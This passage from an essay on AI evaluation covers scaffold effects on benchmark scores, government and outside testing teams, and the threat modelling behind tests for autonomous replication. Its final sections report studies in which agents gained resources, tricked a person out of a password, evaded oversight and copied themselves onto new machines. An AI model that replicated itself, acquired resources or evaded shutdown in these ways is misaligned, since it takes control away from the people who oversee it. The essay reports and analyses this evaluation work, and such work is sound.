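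Not all of this gap comes from skill. The best public agents typically use more computing, for instance by making several attempts and choosing one, which a government can buy. They are also tailored to the test, for example with separate prompts for locating the bug and for writing a new test case, which would be little help in a test of hacking. Two releases of the model shared the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so some of the gap may come from differences between them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the test increasingly contaminated, meaning that its problems or answers have leaked into the models' training. That casts doubt on every score, but it explains little of a gap between two agents built on the same model.

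The gap moved Pimpale and colleagues' forecast of when an agent would fix 90 percent of the bugs from January 2028 with weak elicitation to March 2026 with strong elicitation. Their two forecasts for Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, were much closer together, probably, they thought, because far fewer people had tried to get good results on it. A small gap may therefore show only that few people have worked hard on elicitation.

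The gap in their study is between agents that different teams built for different purposes. Starace (2026), an independent researcher, made a more controlled comparison in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* and preregistered it by publishing the hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. GAIA is a set of questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning through several steps. Starace tried three scaffolds on five models, with three attempts at each of 139 questions. The first scaffold was the ReAct agent that comes with Inspect's library of tests, the second split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third had the model write a plan and then carry it out.

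These are the percentages of correct answers at the harder of the two levels, counting crashed runs as wrong:

| Model | Inspect's default agent | Planner, actor and rater | Plan, then execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 42.6 | 22.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 62.0 | 59.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 69.8 | 65.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

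The difference between the best and worst scaffold for Opus is 14 points. It grows to 28 points in a subset of the data that excludes one kind of crash, which occurred when Anthropic's software mishandled a failed web request. These crashes ended 43 of the 258 Opus runs with the planner, actor and rater scaffold, and none with the default agent. Counting them as wrong answers penalizes the scaffold for a software fault, and under METR's guidelines they would be spurious failures. But excluding them assumes that the model would have done as well on those questions as on the others. Without clean reruns, the true gap could be anywhere between the two figures.

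The study has other limits. Starace turned off the models' reasoning mode because of its cost, although the plan had been to leave it on. This may have widened the gaps, because a scaffold with a separate planning step makes up for some of the lost reasoning. Fifteen of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and level were missing some runs, and all fifteen used Anthropic's models. The default agent had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor, so comparisons with the default agent mix the effects of the tools and of how the scaffold organised the work.

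The two scaffolds with identical tools allow a cleaner comparison. For Opus, they differ by 4 points in the main data and 1 point in the slice without the crashes, and neither difference is distinguishable from zero. So how the scaffold divided the work hardly mattered for Opus, as long as it had some planning step and the better tools. It mattered a lot for Haiku, the weakest of the five models, where the two scaffolds differ by 20 points in the main data and 26 in the slice.

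### Blunders and improvements

A year of METR's work added 8 points, while Opus gained at least 14 when Starace replaced a standard agent with one that needed only three short prompts. These findings are consistent because METR was trying to improve on a simple scaffold that already worked. The largest gaps tend to appear when one of the scaffolds hinders the model, so avoiding a bad scaffold often raises scores more than improving a competent one.

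In METR's 2024 experiment, a scaffold with two tools and a short prompt outperformed AutoGPT and the LangChain agent, even though people had put more work into those two agents. METR concluded that slight changes to prompts or scaffolding can easily make an agent worse by accident.

Even a competent team can blunder at elicitation, as happened with CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. Its makers had built their own scaffold to compare all models on equal terms, and in late 2025 they reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42 percent with it. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then told them that the model did far better in Claude Code. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that they found a score of 78 percent there, which rose to 95 percent after they corrected their grading and dropped an impossible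 task. Yet the older Opus 4.1 had scored almost 10 points better in their scaffold than in Claude Code. They could not explain the reversal. One guess was that detailed instructions that had helped weaker models now hindered stronger ones, and another was that Anthropic had tuned its newer models to Claude Code.

The scaffold was probably not the whole cause in the case of Opus 4.5. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a rerun on a corrected version of the test, in which the model scored 82 percent with the team's scaffold and 90 percent with Claude Code. The gap was even larger for GPT-5.4, which scored 51 percent with the team's scaffold and 95 percent with Codex on the same corrected test. The test had only 39 tasks, but a gap of 44 points is too large to put down to luck.

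Nadgir and colleagues read the logs to find out what had gone wrong. On one task, the links to the data led to a folder that did not exist, so GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. In Codex, it ran the paper's code, hit a crash, worked out the cause and got the right answer. Claude Opus 4.6 also found bad links in the team's scaffold, but it replaced them and solved the task. It scored 100 percent on the whole test with that scaffold, while GPT-5.4 had scored only 51 percent. A team that tested only Opus 4.6 would have concluded that its scaffold worked very well.

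A scaffold can also hold a model back without an obvious bug like a missing folder. GPT-5.4 read its answers from a picture of a graph in 56 percent of its runs with the team's scaffold, but in only 1 percent with Codex, where it usually took them from the program's output. Reading the picture was fairly reliable after the paper's code had run properly, but it worked only about half the time when the agent had given up on that code.

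Some of the differences in this literature are smaller than they look. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold lowered GPT-4o's score on a customer service test from 67 to 40 percent. That is a difference of four tasks out of 15, when identical runs ordinarily varied by about two. A tester who tries many scaffolds on a short test and reports only the best score will show an apparent improvement even if none of the scaffolds is better.

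The line between blunders and improvements is also not perfectly clear. The simple scaffold that Pimpale and colleagues used was not broken, but the best public agent scored nearly twice as high. So improving on a competent baseline can help a lot when a team spends heavily on computing and tailors its agent to one kind of task. METR's scaffolds were meant for many kinds of task, and a government's would have to be too, unless it built a new one for each danger.

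### Has better post-training made scaffolding less valuable?

METR's experiment gives a reason to expect scaffolds to add less as companies increasingly train their models to work as agents. Raw GPT-4 barely worked as an agent, and OpenAI's post-training taught it habits that a scaffold would otherwise have had to elicit.

Some later results fit this. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collected scores from coding tests. GPT-4o scored between 23.2 and 38.8 percent depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2 and 77.6 percent. But an agent that already succeeds three times in four has less room to improve. Compared with the worst scaffold, the best one reduced failures by about 20 percent for GPT-4o and about 16 percent for Opus, so by this measure the effect of scaffolds declined much less. The Opus range also mixes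 two models, so some of it may come from differences between them.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) has better evidence, from a harder coding test with 642 tasks. It tested open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, in a bare scaffold with a single tool and in two richer ones. The scaffold made almost no difference to the scores of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Only one of the six comparisons between scaffolds for these two models was statistically significant, with a difference of 1.7 points. However, Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in the bare scaffold as in the most efficient one.

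Other results point the other way. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests many models, reported in *Why benchmarking is hard* in December 2025 that switching scaffolds changed results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percent for GPT-5 and up to 15 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the data did not support this. Leaving out the crashes, the gap at the easier level did shrink as Anthropic's models got better, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, but at the harder level the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. GPT-5.5, also a leading model, had a gap of only 6 points at the harder level, so the company that trained a model may matter more than how capable the model is.

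The kind of task matters too. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely model rankings matched across different scaffolds. Agreement was high on CORE-Bench, at 0.85, and very low on a web-browsing test, at 0.15, though with wide margins of error. So we may learn little about tests in other areas from the steady scores on coding tests, where companies train their models hardest.

This mixed record suggests that post-training has reduced how much an ingenious scaffold can add, but has done much less to protect a model from a bad one. If models now do best with the particular tools they trained on, post-training may even have created a new way for testers to go wrong, by using unfamiliar ones. The change over time matters less for the dispute about 2023, because post-training for agents was then at an early stage. That should have left a skilled scaffold-builder plenty of room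 to improve results, and METR's year of work in that period produced its 8-point gain.

### Which of the two did a government need?

A new government team first needed to avoid blunders, because a bad scaffold is a likely reason for a model to score zero on tasks it can do. A newcomer could easily have chosen a bad scaffold in 2023, when AutoGPT was among the best-known agents.

It is less clear that avoiding this took a specialist. METR's simplest scaffold was very simple, and the repairs to the LangChain agent fixed problems familiar to anyone who has run programs on a server. A competent engineer who wrote a plain loop, read the failed runs and fixed what was broken might have come close to METR's 30 percent. But the people who built METR's simplest scaffold had spent months watching agents fail. Without a direct test of newcomers, the public agents are only a rough substitute, and METR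 did not quantify how much worse they were.

Experienced evaluators also make mistakes. The makers of CORE-Bench had tested many models before they published a score for Opus 4.5 that was far too low. Inspect's default agent, which comes from an institute full of evaluators, was the worst of Starace's three agents for four of the five models at the harder level. Epoch AI reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that scores rose significantly in February 2026, after it upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits. These teams found their mistakes by trying a different setup or by listening to someone who had. Nadgir and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 could each solve every task in the corrected CORE-Bench with at least one of three scaffolds. Running a second scaffold is therefore an easy check, and it requires no special intuition about the model. It was harder in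 2023, when METR struggled to find other agents that would work on its tasks.

Improving on a competent baseline takes longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR's main paper on time horizons, reports that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks on elicitation for each of two models, OpenAI's o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR ran the other models on the same scaffolds with minor changes at most. Kwa and colleagues thought good elicitation could make a very large difference, and they called their results a reasonable lower bound. If METR could manage this effort for only two models, a government preparing for a summit in November 2023 could hardly have planned to do it for every model and every danger.

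Skilled elicitation matters more the closer a model is to being dangerous. In its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR projected that, on an aggressive reading of the trend, OpenAI's models might reach a time horizon of about 13 hours within six months. It considered anything below 20 hours too little for the catastrophes it had in mind. Removing seven faulty tasks raised the model's current horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes but didn't change METR's verdict. Had METR relied on Codex and its estimate of less than an hour, it would have badly underestimated the model but presumably still have judged the risk to be low.

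If a model were nearer to a threshold, an error of that size could reverse the conclusion. METR's protocol therefore adds a safety margin for improvements that the testers have not found. A cautious margin can make up for a lack of skill, though it causes some false alarms. One purpose of METR's 2024 experiment was to decide how large the margin should be, which was possible only because METR had both a simple agent and the results of a year spent trying to improve it. A government using such a margin would still have needed access to somebody who could judge its size.

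## Have people from outside the safety community done comparable work?

Many people with no background in AI risk have built agents, written tests for them or worked for the Taskforce under contract. None of this was a controlled test of newcomers, but it gives some idea of what capable people can do without years in the field.

Outsiders who tried and failed mostly published nothing, so the examples below show what some outsiders could do but little about the average one. This is less of a problem for a government, since it can choose whom to hire. Pure outsiders are also hard to find, and several of the people below had worked at OpenAI or had taken money from a foundation that funds AI safety research.

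### Software

In October 2022 Shunyu Yao, a doctoral student at Princeton, and colleagues at Princeton and Google published ReAct, a method for building AI agents. With only one or two worked examples in the prompt, it beat specially trained systems by 34 percentage points on a household text game and 10 points on a simulated shopping site. Yao's supervisor, Karthik Narasimhan, had co-written OpenAI's first GPT paper, so the team had ties to the leading companies. But its members came to agents through research on language and text games, not through concern about AI risk.

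ARC Evals used much the same method when it tested early versions of GPT-4. OpenAI's system card describes a simple loop in which the model could reason, run code and delegate work to copies of itself. The safety community's specialists were therefore not ahead of published research on basic agent design.

Toran Bruce Richards, who ran a small video game company, released AutoGPT on 30 March 2023, sixteen days after GPT-4 came out. So an outsider could build an agent quickly, but not necessarily a good one. After five months of work by volunteers, AutoGPT still did worse than METR's simplest scaffold.

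The Princeton group did much better. In October 2023 Carlos Jimenez, John Yang, Yao and others published the original SWE-bench, with 2,294 problems from Python projects whose own tests decide whether a fix works. The best model they tried fixed only 2 percent, partly because of poor elicitation. They showed the models some files and asked for a fix in one go, with no chance to run anything. Six months later they released SWE-agent, which gave the model a command line and simple commands for searching, viewing and editing files. With it, GPT-4 Turbo solved 12.5 percent of the problems, up from 1.3 percent.

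The Princeton team also tried GPT-4 Turbo with a bare command line on a subset of 300 problems, and it solved 11 percent. Their special commands raised that to 18 percent, a gain of 7 percentage points, which is about what METR gained in its year of work on GPT-4. These figures can't rank the two teams, because the tasks were different and METR was building for many kinds of task while Princeton was building for one. But they are strong evidence that good graduate students could improve an agent.

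SWE-bench had serious faults. In 2024 OpenAI, working with the benchmark's makers, had 93 professional programmers check 1,699 of the problems. The programmers flagged 61 percent for tests that might reject a correct fix, and 38 percent for descriptions that were too vague. OpenAI kept 500 sound problems as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score with a public agent was 33 percent on this version and 16 percent on the original, which had therefore badly understated the model's ability. OpenAI's Preparedness team, which looks for dangerous abilities, organised the repair because it wanted to use the benchmark as one measure of autonomy, but the people who found the faults were ordinary programmers following written instructions.

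In software, outsiders did comparable work, some of it before the specialists. The Princeton group took about six months to go from having a test but no agent to having a good agent, and somebody else had to fix problems in the test. A government could have hired such people in 2023, but it might have had trouble telling them apart from AutoGPT's developers, whose agent was far more famous.

### Hacking

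The Taskforce itself bought a good deal of help from outside the safety community. The Frontier AI Taskforce had eleven partners by the end of October 2023, and only four of them were safety nonprofits: ARC Evals, Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and Apollo Research. The other seven were:

- Trail of Bits, a security firm
- Gryphon Scientific, a biosafety consultancy
- RAND, a policy research institute
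- Faculty and Advai, two British AI companies
- the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public control of new technology
- OpenMined, which builds open-source tools for giving outsiders access to data and models

Trail of Bits, the partner for cybersecurity, is a doubtful example of an outside team because of who led the work. Heidy Khlaaf's speciality was verifying software for safety-critical systems, a much older field than AI safety. But according to the Frontier AI Taskforce, she had also led the safety evaluation of Codex, a programming model, while at OpenAI. Few security consultants in 2023 had evaluated the safety of a leading model inside the company that made it.

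The firm's later record is better evidence. In August 2025 Trail of Bits came second in the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Entrants had to build systems that used language models to find and patch software flaws without human help. Attackers also start by finding flaws, so a team that can build a strong system for this contest can build much of what is needed to test AI models for dangerous hacking abilities.

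Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, provides a cleaner comparison. In April 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a test on which leading models did poorly at exploiting memory errors. Two months later Sergei Glazunov and Mark Brand of Project Zero reported giving models what a human researcher would want, including a debugger, a way to browse the code, room to reason and several attempts. The top score rose from 0.05 to a perfect 1.00 on one group of problems and from 0.24 to 0.76 on a harder group.

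This is one of the largest elicitation gaps on record, and both sides of the dispute can cite it. Meta's engineers knew machine learning but published scores that made the models look nearly harmless, which supports the view that general competence is not enough. But the people who closed the gap were vulnerability researchers, and they did so mainly by applying their knowledge of how people in their field work.

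Universities also produced a hacking test that governments found useful. Cybench, which a Stanford team published in August 2024, has 40 tasks from four hacking contests and records how long the fastest human team took on each. Most of its authors were students. Its senior authors included the cryptographer Dan Boneh and the language-model researcher Percy Liang. Liang has some ties to the safety community. In 2017 he received about $1.3 million from Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of AI safety, partly so that he could spend time on the subject. But making Cybench mostly took knowledge of hacking contests and patience in getting old challenges to run again. The American government's institute used it within months to test new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

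For hacking, security specialists seem to have had the scarce knowledge, and a government could have hired them without recruiting from the safety community. But Project Zero's results and Cybench both appeared in mid-2024, when agents were much better known than a year earlier, so they don't show that the same people would have been ready for a summit in November 2023.

### Biology

Gryphon Scientific had long experience in assessing biological risk. In the 2010s, the US National Institutes of Health hired it to study the risks and benefits of experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Earlier in 2023, it had also worked with Anthropic's staff to test Claude, so it already had some training from people in the safety community when the Taskforce hired it.

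That contract came late. North East Technology Park's *Frontier AI Taskforce brings in leading technical organisations to research risks* (2023), a reprint of the government's announcement, is dated 19 October, thirteen days before the summit. Gryphon, Faculty and Advai were to study questions such as how much AI systems could improve people's abilities in specialised fields. Thirteen days was too short to learn the field and finish a study, although the firms may have begun work before the announcement.

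Faculty was a data science company that had worked for many parts of the British government. Advai, according to Carruthers (2023), writing for the company, had grown out of contracts with the Ministry of Defence. Neither had come out of the alignment nonprofits. The Taskforce evidently thought that commercial firms could do some of its work, but its progress reports list the three firms without describing what any of them delivered. They are therefore evidence of what the government was willing to buy, and hardly any evidence of quality. (Faculty's later work for Anthropic is a better sign that it had learned the trade.)

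RAND did publish results. Christopher Mouton, an engineer whom the Taskforce had named as one of its contacts there, led a study in which small teams planned a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a language model. In January 2024 he and his colleagues reported no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. With so few teams, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. It is also doubtful that RAND counts as an outsider, since it received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. But the study was essentially a trial with human subjects, so it needed people who can run such trials and biologists who can judge whether a plan is workable. It made little use of scaffolds.

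FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale AI, a commercial firm that made its name labelling data for AI companies, released a test of chemical risk called DualChem in October 2026, in partnership with the US government's testing centre. Scale had earlier worked with the Center for AI Safety on a test of dangerous knowledge, so it too had learned partly from the safety community.

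Biology therefore gives the weakest support to the claim that a government needed AI safety recruits. Few such recruits knew which steps in making a weapon are hard, and the people who did know worked in biodefence. The biologists lacked a way to tell whether a model scored low because it couldn't answer or because it refused to. Somebody had to get the model to answer, either by finding prompts that worked or by obtaining a version without the usual safeguards from its developer. One or two people could do that for a whole team of biologists.

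### The American centre after 2025

The United States set up an AI Safety Institute soon after Britain did. Its first head of safety was Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's language model alignment team and co-founded the nonprofit that ran ARC Evals. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the autumn of 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. If a new staff had produced good evaluations under this new leadership, that would be strong evidence that government testing did not need recruits from the safety community.

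The centre kept producing evaluations. By the end of September 2025, it had compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, as GovConExec reported, and found the American models better on almost every measure. NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, also lists later assessments of two models from another Chinese company, Z.ai.

The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how good the work was. DeepSeek released the model on 24 April 2026, and CAISI (2026) published results on nine benchmarks in five fields a week later. Two of the benchmarks were its own. One, which it kept private, tests whether a model can rewrite command-line programs in another language. The other has 285 hard hacking challenges from a training platform at Arizona State University. The centre first reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a set of science questions to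 rule out a mistake in its set-up. It also chose its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick ones that suited its conclusion.

For tests that needed an agent, the centre used the ready-made ReAct agent that comes with Inspect. This agent combines an idea from Princeton and Google with software from the British institute. The centre admits that its scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, probably because of differences in prompts, scaffolds and token budgets. For Claude Opus 4.6, the gap on that test was less than two points. The centre measured 79 percent, while Anthropic reported an average of 80.8 percent over 25 trials.

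The centre's main finding was that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, while DeepSeek's own figures suggested a gap of about two months. To place the models on a single scale, the centre used a method from school examinations. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ rises from 0 to 1 and is 0.5 when ability equals difficulty. The centre then found the values that best fit all the results. Any expert in educational testing would know how to do this, which is a small point in favour of hiring more widely.

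A generic scaffold might have contributed to the eight-month gap by holding DeepSeek's model back. The model did much worse than GPT-5.5 on the centre's two agent tests, scoring 32 percent against 71 on hacking and 44 against 78 on rewriting programs. But it was also far behind on abstract puzzles, at 46 percent against 79, and the centre doesn't list those among its agent tests. The scaffold is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

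This is competent work, but we can't learn much from it about outsiders because the evaluation doesn't name the people who did it. They may have been new staff, or people who had worked under Christiano and were using methods they had developed then. We can infer little about the engineers from changes in leadership. One director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In October the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House, but the report did not name them (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026).

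The centre's later troubles are not good evidence for the scarcity side either, because a small office with no permanent head would publish less regardless of its staff's background. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) described the centre in November as tiny, without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. The last claim needs qualifying, since NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on the centre's draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people with a task.

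The centre's purpose had changed too. The focus areas that NIST (2026) presented in March were mostly about spreading American AI, protecting it and tracking competition with China. Comparing a Chinese model with American ones requires sound, repeatable testing, but not deciding which abilities would make an autonomous system dangerous. That was the skill most likely to be rare, and the centre could have done this work very well without it.

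### The ordinary academic evaluation

The examples so far are mostly good teams. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) gives a broader picture of outsiders' work. It audited 18,574 papers from 2022 to 2026 that tested language models in medicine, law, education, programming, science and other fields. Misha Salahshoor belongs to a student AI safety group, so the audit comes partly from the safety community, but the two researchers preregistered their main hypotheses and methods.

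The audit used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. The scale is arbitrary, with GPT-5 fixed at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142.0 and Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.9, a difference of 7.9 points. For each paper, the audit compared the best model tested with the best one publicly available at the time of the test. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between those two Claude models. The best available score rose by about 12.5 points a year over most of this period, so 10.45 points is roughly ten months of progress.

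This figure depends heavily on when the tests took place, and most papers don't give a date. Where the date was missing, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the test happened 180 days before publication. The median gap rose to 14.84 points if they assumed no delay and fell to 3.83 if they assumed a year. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score, the median gap was 3.52 points, or between three and four months of progress. At least a quarter of these papers tested the best model available. People who record the date may be more careful, so the gap may be larger in the other papers. But a lag of three or four months is too short to suggest that a team lacks a rare skill.

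Other things could account for the lag. The leading model may cost many times more than an older one, and a researcher without a grant for computing may have to use whatever is free. A paper may also spend so long in review that newer models come out before it is published. Gringras and Salahshoor discuss these causes but don't estimate how much each contributes. Outsiders generally have limited access, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments of AI rely on public information and public products. A government tester with early access to a model would not have had this problem.

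Some of the lag is harder to excuse. In 810 of the 8,775 papers from 2025, the best model tested was GPT-3.5 or older. Most of these papers named the model only as "ChatGPT", which the audit counted as GPT-3.5. The researchers may have used a better model, but failing to specify which one is still poor reporting.

The findings about disclosure reflect worse on the outsiders, because a lack of money or access can't explain them. Many recent models can reason at length before answering, and users can often switch this on or off. Of 524 papers that tested such a model and had readable full text, only 111 (21.2 percent) reported whether reasoning was on. Of the papers on models that could use tools, 5.6 percent reported whether the model had any. Only 36 of 3,052 papers, about 1.2 percent, reported every applicable setting. Reporting these settings takes a sentence or two, and researchers who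 followed METR's guidelines would have considered them.

A paper that leaves out a setting may still have used the right one, so these figures measure reporting, not elicitation. No one has estimated how many of the papers would have reached a different conclusion with a better set-up. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how losses could add up by reducing a score of 80.8 percent on SWE-bench Verified to 9.9 percent in nine steps. But only three of the steps come from direct measurements, and each of those also changes the model, so the illustration doesn't show what poor elicitation alone would do.

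The audit's main limitation is that it includes people such as doctors who want to know whether a chatbot can read a heart trace, while the opposing claim is about competent machine-learning engineers. The median gap also varied by field, from 3.09 points for scientific reasoning to 12.63 for education. Coding papers, whose authors presumably know most about software, were the most likely to report every setting, but only 2.4 percent did. That figure counts against the opposing claim because it suggests that technical people don't learn good evaluation habits just by using models, and that somebody has to teach them or check their work.

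### General autonomy

Outsiders were testing general-purpose agents by July 2023, when a team at Carnegie Mellon University published WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on working copies of websites such as a shop and a discussion forum. Their GPT-4 agent completed 14 percent of the tasks, while people completed 78 percent. Another outside team, led from the customer service software company ASAPP, later got GPT-4 to 33.5 percent with a better scaffold, which showed that the first score was too low by more than half.

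ARC Evals published a report a few days after WebArena. It used only 12 tasks, which ARC Evals had chosen to show whether a model could gather resources, copy itself and adapt. They included tricking a university employee into giving up a password and setting up a language model on a new server. The Carnegie Mellon team had built the larger and more convenient test, and nothing suggests that its members were worse engineers. But a government that ran WebArena would have learned very little about whether GPT-4 could escape, because WebArena tested tasks such as editing a shop's product list.

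The Taskforce divided the work in the same way. It went to specialist firms for security and biology, to ARC Evals for risks just beyond the frontier, and to Apollo Research for loss of human control. No team from outside the safety community seems to have tested a model for autonomous replication in 2023. The best-known attempt by such a team, from researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, came only in December 2024. For general autonomy, outsiders could build and improve the agents, but there is no early example of them deciding what to test for. They may not have been able to, or they may have thought the danger too remote to be worth their time.

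## Was threat modelling for autonomy a rarer skill?

Choosing what to test for requires different knowledge from building agents. In autonomous replication, for example, a model acquires resources and runs copies of itself without human help. An evaluator has to work out what this would involve, which parts a tester can imitate safely, and how well a model would have to do before anyone should worry. In early 2023, ARC Evals was the only group known to have tried such a test on a leading model.

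### From a story to a score

Beth Barnes, who started ARC Evals after working at OpenAI and DeepMind, explained the method in Filan's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024). Her team begins with a story of how something very bad might happen, lists what the model would have to do in that story, and turns each activity into a task that a tester can run many times. People who make ordinary benchmarks more often start with an abstract ability, such as reasoning, or with questions that are easy to collect.

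An early web page from ARC Evals describes a scenario for autonomous replication in which an AI survives on a cloud server, obtains money and computing, and uses them to make more copies of itself. One of the test tasks was to install an openly available language model on a server. That model substituted for GPT-4 because the testers did not have GPT-4's weights (the numbers that make up the model). If the model being tested wrote an email that could do harm, a researcher blocked the email and replied as the recipient.

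Each stand-in makes the test less like the story. Barnes gave the example of an AI that pays criminals for the use of servers while a government tries to stop it. Testers can't let a model do this. She thought the most realistic test might be a single task lasting several weeks and costing up to tens of thousands of dollars in computing. Testers therefore use shorter tasks and have to argue that the results still indicate how dangerous a model is. The tasks can also be bad measures of skill. An Anthropic engineer scored zero on one that was meant to mark a serious level of ability, after spending the whole time on an ambitious idea that didn't work.

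Deciding which result should cause concern is harder still. Suppose an agent must get through four stages to replicate, and succeeds at them in 90, 80, 50 and 20 percent of attempts, an average of 60 percent. If the stages are independent and it gets one attempt at each, its chance of completing all four is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2, or about 7 percent. If it can try each stage ten times without anyone noticing, its chance is about 89 percent.

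Any competent engineer could measure the four success rates. Whether to use 7 or 89 percent depends on how quickly cloud companies, banks and the police would react to a failed attempt. In its March 2024 protocol, METR listed the speed and effectiveness of society's response among the questions it had not answered. The safety community had no special expertise in catching fraud, so a government might have done better to ask a bank about this.

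### Three years of tests

ARC Evals published its first account of testing GPT-4 and Claude on 17 March 2023, three days after GPT-4's release. Barnes wrote that the tests focused on whether a model could gain resources and evade human oversight on its own. OpenAI invited the group because it was worried about power-seeking. Theoretical work, much of it by safety researchers, suggested that gaining power would help an agent achieve almost any goal. OpenAI let the testers use several early versions of GPT-4 but not train them further. In these preliminary tests, the model was ineffective at replicating itself.

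Megan Kinniment and colleagues at ARC Evals published the fuller report that summer. Their agents, built on GPT-4 and Claude, completed only the easiest of the 12 tasks and made some progress on harder ones. The team thought an agent would need to complete nearly all of the tasks before it could replicate in the real world, but did not think its tests could rule out replication by the next generation of models. In 2024 OpenAI and Google DeepMind ran similar tests on their own models and reported that the models could do only a few of the important steps.

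*The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which METR published later in 2024, redefined the threat as an AI that could acquire the resources it needs, keep them and evade attempts to shut it down. But by the time METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, it was relying mainly on general software tasks, such as building a program that plays an unfamiliar board game well. METR used argument to link the scores on these tasks to the threat. Agents that could handle hour-long programming tasks still made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine, so METR doubted they could hide from fraud investigators for long.

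AISI, by contrast, built more tests of replication itself. Its 2025 benchmark, RepliBench, has 20 evaluations, including passing a bank's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud company. According to AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on 11 of these evaluations, and two models had exceeded 60 percent by summer 2025. The leading models were good at obtaining money and computing power in simplified settings, but struggled to copy themselves onto the new machines and stay there. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in the real world, and it had no evidence of a model trying to replicate unprompted.

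### The announcement from Shanghai

The best test of whether outsiders could do this work came from Fudan University. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) reported that two fairly ordinary models, the roughly 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, could already copy themselves. The team chose models it could run on its own machines because a copied agent that depended on OpenAI's servers would stop working if OpenAI switched them off.

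The researchers built a scaffold that gave the model a command line and, at each step, had it write down what it understood, what it was missing, what it had learned and what it planned to do over the next three steps. They told the agent to replicate itself as a running instance on the local device and gave it no further help. A trial counted as a success if a separate copy was working at the end. Qwen succeeded in nine of ten trials and Llama in five. Neither model refused. In one failed trial, the agent suspected that two programs were in conflict and shut down the one running its own model.

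Ten trials can show that something is possible, since one success is enough, but they are too few to explain why Qwen did better. If the two models were equally capable, a gap this large would still occur about 14 percent of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples. The team suggested that Qwen might have done better because it sought more feedback, but the gap may be due to chance.

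Critics objected that the team had asked a much easier question than ARC Evals had. The agent started in a folder that held its weights, its code and the scripts for running them, on hardware that could support a second copy. It didn't have to steal its weights, earn money, rent a server or avoid discovery. Pan and colleagues knew of a harder version in which the AI pays for its own processors, but left it to future work. They defended their task as similar in complexity to OpenAI's and DeepMind's. However, they had not run those companies' models or tasks, so their result doesn't show that the companies had missed anything.

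The group's second paper, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, comes closest to a reply. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models and found that 11 could copy themselves at least once in ten trials, with the most successful managing it seven times. This time the agent had to log in to a separate virtual machine, move its files there and find out which software was missing. The researchers match these steps to the tasks that ARC Evals, DeepMind and OpenAI had used. They argue that the Fudan task was in one way more worrying, because an agent that copies its whole self, rather than installing some other model, produces something that can replicate again.

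That is a fair criticism of the earlier tests. But the paper's "resource acquisition" step was logging in with credentials the researchers had put in the instructions, so the original objection still applies. Pan and colleagues also thought OpenAI and DeepMind had failed to draw out their models' full ability, though they admitted the companies had disclosed too little about their scaffolds to settle this.

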